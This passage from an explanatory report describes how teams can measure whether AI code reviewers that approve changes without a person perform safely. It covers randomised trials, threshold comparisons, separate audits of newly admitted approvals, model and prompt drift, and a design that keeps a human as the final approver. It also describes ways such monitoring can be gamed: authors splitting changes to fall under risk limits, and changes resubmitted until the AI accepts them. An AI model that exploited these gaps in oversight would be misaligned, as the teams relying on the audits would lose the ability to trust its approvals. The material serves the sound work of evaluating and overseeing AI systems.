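Other trials have randomised AI assistance, mostly to measure speed. At the Indian online pharmacy Tata 1mg, *DeputyDev* (2025) divided pull requests into one group that got an AI review and two control groups. The second control group is useful because any difference between the two shows how much results vary by chance. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that the AI cut average review time by 23 percent and average review time per line of code by 40 percent. The analysis left out the largest quarter of pull requests and the smallest tenth, so the result may not apply to large changes.

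Google found less benefit in 2023, when it gave a random half of its developers an AI tool that comments on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in review time or in the number of exchanges between author and reviewer. Meta's randomised trial of AI-generated fixes also measured review time and whether engineers used the fixes. In all of these trials, people still decided whether to approve the changes, so the results can't show what happens when an AI's approval replaces a person's.

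### Comparing changes near a threshold

Suppose a router lets the AI approve changes with a risk score below 50 and sends the rest to people. A change that scores 49 is probably much like one that scores 51, so a jump in faults at 50 would suggest that the switch between AI and human approval caused it. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The AI usually won't approve every change below the threshold, so the team should compare the share of bad changes among all merged changes on each side, then divide the difference by the share the AI approved just below the threshold. With a threshold of 50, if 1.3 percent of merged changes just below it are bad and 1.0 percent just above it are, the difference is 0.3 percentage points. If the AI approved 60 percent of the changes just below and the rest went to people as before, the bad rate among the changes the AI approved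 rose by 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5 percentage points.

This comparison fails if authors can choose their side of the threshold. In Meta's trial, more diffs fell below the high-risk threshold when staying below it spared authors a dialog box. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) explains that authors at Tealium, a software company that labels pull requests by risk, can remove the label for more than 1,000 lines by splitting the request. Careful authors who split or rework their changes move them to the AI's side, so the human side is left with more changes from hurried authors. Using each change's first score, before the author has responded to it, removes part of this problem.

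A threshold at 50 also gives no evidence about a change that scores 80. Several thresholds help somewhat. Meta's organisations set their own limits for RADAR, so a diff at the 30th percentile might land automatically in one organisation but need a person's approval in another. If the organisations are similar enough, comparing them would show how well automatic approval works at that level of risk. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) uses such differences to choose new thresholds, but without stronger assumptions its method can only find a range of possible effects at scores away from the existing thresholds.

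### Adjusting past data

The weakest design uses past approvals and corrects for recorded differences such as size, author and risk score, often by standardisation or regression. It works only if the records capture everything that affected both who approved a change and how it turned out, which they rarely do. At Vercel, for example, engineers could ask for a human review whenever they were worried, but the data doesn't record whether they were.

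Adjusted results can also depend heavily on the method. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. In one model, adopting AI raised a developer's monthly pull requests by 42 percent. Another model, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, found a 14 percent rise that might have been due to chance. Bodkin and colleagues found that pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the data by contributor. An adjusted comparison of AI and human approvals should likewise report results from several reasonable methods.

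Statistical adjustment can't show how well the AI would review kinds of changes it never receives. This is the selective labels problem. If people handle all approvals of authentication changes, a regression can still estimate the AI's performance on them, but only by assuming that its record on other code predicts that performance. The team needs shadow verdicts from the AI on those changes.

### Judging the newly admitted changes

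When a team widens what the AI may approve, measuring old and new approvals together can hide problems with the new ones. Suppose 0.1 percent of the old approvals are wrong, and the AI makes an equal number of new ones, of which 0.9 percent are wrong. Overall, 0.5 percent of approvals are wrong, which the team might accept without noticing that the new approvals are wrong nine times as often as the old ones.

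A small expansion makes problems with the new approvals even harder to see in the overall share. If there are a tenth as many new approvals as old ones, the overall share is only 0.17 percent. A team that expands in many small steps could therefore see a reassuring overall share after each step while the newest approvals get steadily worse.

The team should audit the new approvals separately. A random sample of 500 from the equal mix would contain about 250 new approvals, two or three of them wrong. The team already has an estimate for the old group, so it can use all 500 checks on new approvals and expect to find four or five wrong ones.

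A wrong-approval rate of 0.9 percent may still be acceptable. If people wrongly approved 1.2 percent of the same kind of changes, the expansion would reduce the number of faults. The team can compare the two rates by randomly assigning half of the newly eligible changes to the AI and the rest to people for the first month or two. The team was going to expand gradually anyway, so the only extra work is checking the approvals.

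### RADAR's move to the 50th percentile

RADAR expanded in this way, from the safest 25 percent of diffs to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues report that the approval rate then reached 60.31 percent, but they don't give the rate before the change. They also report that the diffs RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other diffs, but these ratios cover all the diffs it reviewed, not just those the expansion added.

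Those ratios do set an upper limit. In the worst case, every revert and incident came from the newly admitted diffs, so the rate among those diffs is the overall rate divided by their share of the total. Since Meta hasn't published that share, the table shows three possible values.

| Newly admitted share of RADAR's diffs | Highest possible incident rate, relative to non-RADAR diffs | Highest possible revert rate, relative to non-RADAR diffs |
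|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/5 | 3.3 times |
| 25% | 2/25 | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1/25 | 2/3 |

The incident figures are fairly reassuring, since even the worst-case rate in the table is well below the rate for other diffs. The revert figures are much less reassuring. If the new diffs made up a tenth of the total, Meta could have reverted them more than three times as often as non-RADAR diffs without contradicting anything in the paper, though this extreme case is probably far from the truth.

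This evidence is not enough to support Adams and colleagues' suggestion that a wider threshold can admit more diffs without a proportional rise in incidents. They would need incident rates by risk band. They acknowledge that Meta may have changed the model, the validation rules or the set of automated sources at about the same time.

Meta probably has the data for a better test. Before the change, people reviewed diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Suppose the share of these diffs that led to reverts rose from 0.6 percent before the change to 0.9 percent after it, while the share in the next band, from the 50th to the 75th percentile, rose from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. People approved the diffs in that band throughout. Subtracting its 0.1-point rise from the lower band's 0.3-point rise leaves 0.2 points that may be due to the new threshold. This assumes that both rates would otherwise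 have changed by the same amount, which may not hold, because RADAR relieves human reviewers of some work and they may then review the higher band more carefully.

### When an old estimate stops applying

An audit describes one version of an AI reviewer working on one mix of changes. Several things can make it out of date:

| What happens | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The team changes the model, instructions or tools | A new version in the log, and different verdicts on the same test changes | Rerun the test set before switching, and audit live approvals afterwards |
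| Authors split changes so that they qualify | More changes just under a size or risk limit, and more changes for each task | Start a new audit if the mix or the approval rate within a risk group shifts |
| Managers set a target for the approval rate | Higher approval rates within risk groups, and more resubmissions of nearly identical code | Start a new audit |
| People are left with harder work | Higher human revert rates overall, but not within risk groups | Measure the human reviewers again; the AI's own estimate still applies |

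A model that is better overall can still be worse at some of the work. Between February and July 2026, the best agent's score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent, so an audit from February may greatly underestimate a model released in July. But Yang and colleagues found that some upgrades also brought regressions of up to 8.9 percent, where the new model missed bugs that the old one had caught. Claude Opus 5 had few regressions, but its lead over other models was much smaller on refactoring than on new features. Since routers send AI reviewers a lot of refactoring, a team could see less improvement than it would expect from the overall score.

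Changes to a prompt can also have uneven effects. Asking for more comprehensive findings helped GPT-5.6 Sol catch about 5 percentage points more bugs but made little difference to Opus 5. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, also asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix led to more false alarms with almost no gain in detection. Reviewers accepted 0.8 percent of faulty programs instead of 1.0 percent. A team that watched only the approval rate might mistake such false alarms for better detection.

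Some AI reviewers change continuously. Intercom, for example, refines its reviewer's guidance as engineers mark comments helpful or unhelpful. A full audit after every edit would be impractical, so a team could group edits into monthly releases and test each release. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes another compromise, in which Meta ran randomised trials with the first model that wrote its fixes, then gave later models to all engineers at once and relied on offline tests and monitoring. That is reasonable for a tool that makes suggestions, but an AI that approves changes also needs its approvals checked.

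Splitting a change is often good practice, and Intercom encourages it, but it can hide faults that appear only when the parts are combined. For example, one change at the online shop might add a new rounding function, and the next might switch refunds to it. Each looks fine alone, but refunds are wrong once both merge. Checkers should therefore see related changes together, and the team should also count faults per task. A study by He and colleagues shows how to test for splitting. The company they studied had a target for merged pull requests per engineer, which gives people a reason to split their work. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, so splitting doesn't seem to explain the company's increase in pull requests.

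Intercom's article mentions a goal of having AI approve more than 50 percent of pull requests and argues that the purpose is to remove a bottleneck. But a team can also reach that goal by loosening the AI's instructions or by resubmitting a change until the AI accepts it. If an AI has a 70 percent chance of catching a fault on each independent attempt, the faulty change has a 66 percent chance of being approved within three attempts. The log should link repeated submissions of the same change so that the team can see how many attempts each approval took.

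The comparison with people can go out of date even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose people approve 6,000 easy changes, 0.2 percent of them wrongly, and 4,000 hard ones, 2 percent of them wrongly. Overall, 0.92 percent of their approvals are wrong. If the AI takes over 5,000 of the easy changes, that figure rises to 1.64 percent, even though people are as accurate as before on each kind of change.

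Human reviewers' accuracy may also change. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Vercel's reviewers had less to do after its trial began, and they raised security concerns more often. A team can't assume that human reviewers will get better or worse, so it should measure them again before claiming that the AI is more accurate.

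Some shifts will leave no obvious sign. Checking 25 random approvals a week takes about eight hours and gives 325 checks a quarter. If the wrong-approval share rose from 1 to 3 percent, the team would find about ten wrong approvals in a quarter instead of three.

### Whether to randomise risky changes

People who favour letting AI approve some risky changes at random can point out that human approval is a weak safeguard. Buenahora cites a study at Cisco in which reviewers found far fewer defects once they had read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting. *The End of Code Review* argues that an agent can take in the whole file, the tests and the project's history, and is equally thorough at any hour. A more practical argument is that companies are already widening what AI may approve, and without randomised trials they will rely on before-and-after figures like RADAR's.

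But access to more context doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 95.6 percent of agent runs opened the file containing the bug, but only 56.2 percent identified the bug. On one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI should work without human oversight only on narrow changes with minor consequences.

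A randomised trial on risky changes may also do harm without showing whether the AI or people review better. Suppose the AI would wrongly approve 6 percent of high-risk changes and people 4 percent. If a team assigned 500 changes to each, it could expect ten additional bad changes to reach customers, who would not have agreed to the risk. The margin of error on the 2-point difference would be about 2.7 points, so the team might not know which approver was better.

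Teams can learn most of what they need to know while people keep the final decision. At Cortex, which sells software for managing engineering teams, an AI reviews every pull request and can request changes, but a person always gives the approval. Such a team could record the AI's verdict on every risky change and show it to the human reviewer in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out the statistics for this design and applies them to a trial in which judges saw a risk assessment in some cases but not others before deciding on pretrial release. The design compares people alone, people with AI advice, and the AI alone, even though the AI never makes a decision.

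The human reviewer would stop some of the changes that the AI wrongly approved, and audits would find some that both missed. Some risk remains because a reviewer who sees a wrong AI approval may follow it, but the trial would measure how often that happens. The trial wouldn't show how authors behave when they know that only an AI will read their code.

For most risky changes, this is better than random AI approval. If the AI then catches at least as many serious faults as the team's own reviewers, a randomised trial becomes easier to justify. The trial could start with changes behind feature flags that the team can switch off within minutes. It should exclude changes that delete customer records, because reverting the code would not restore the records.
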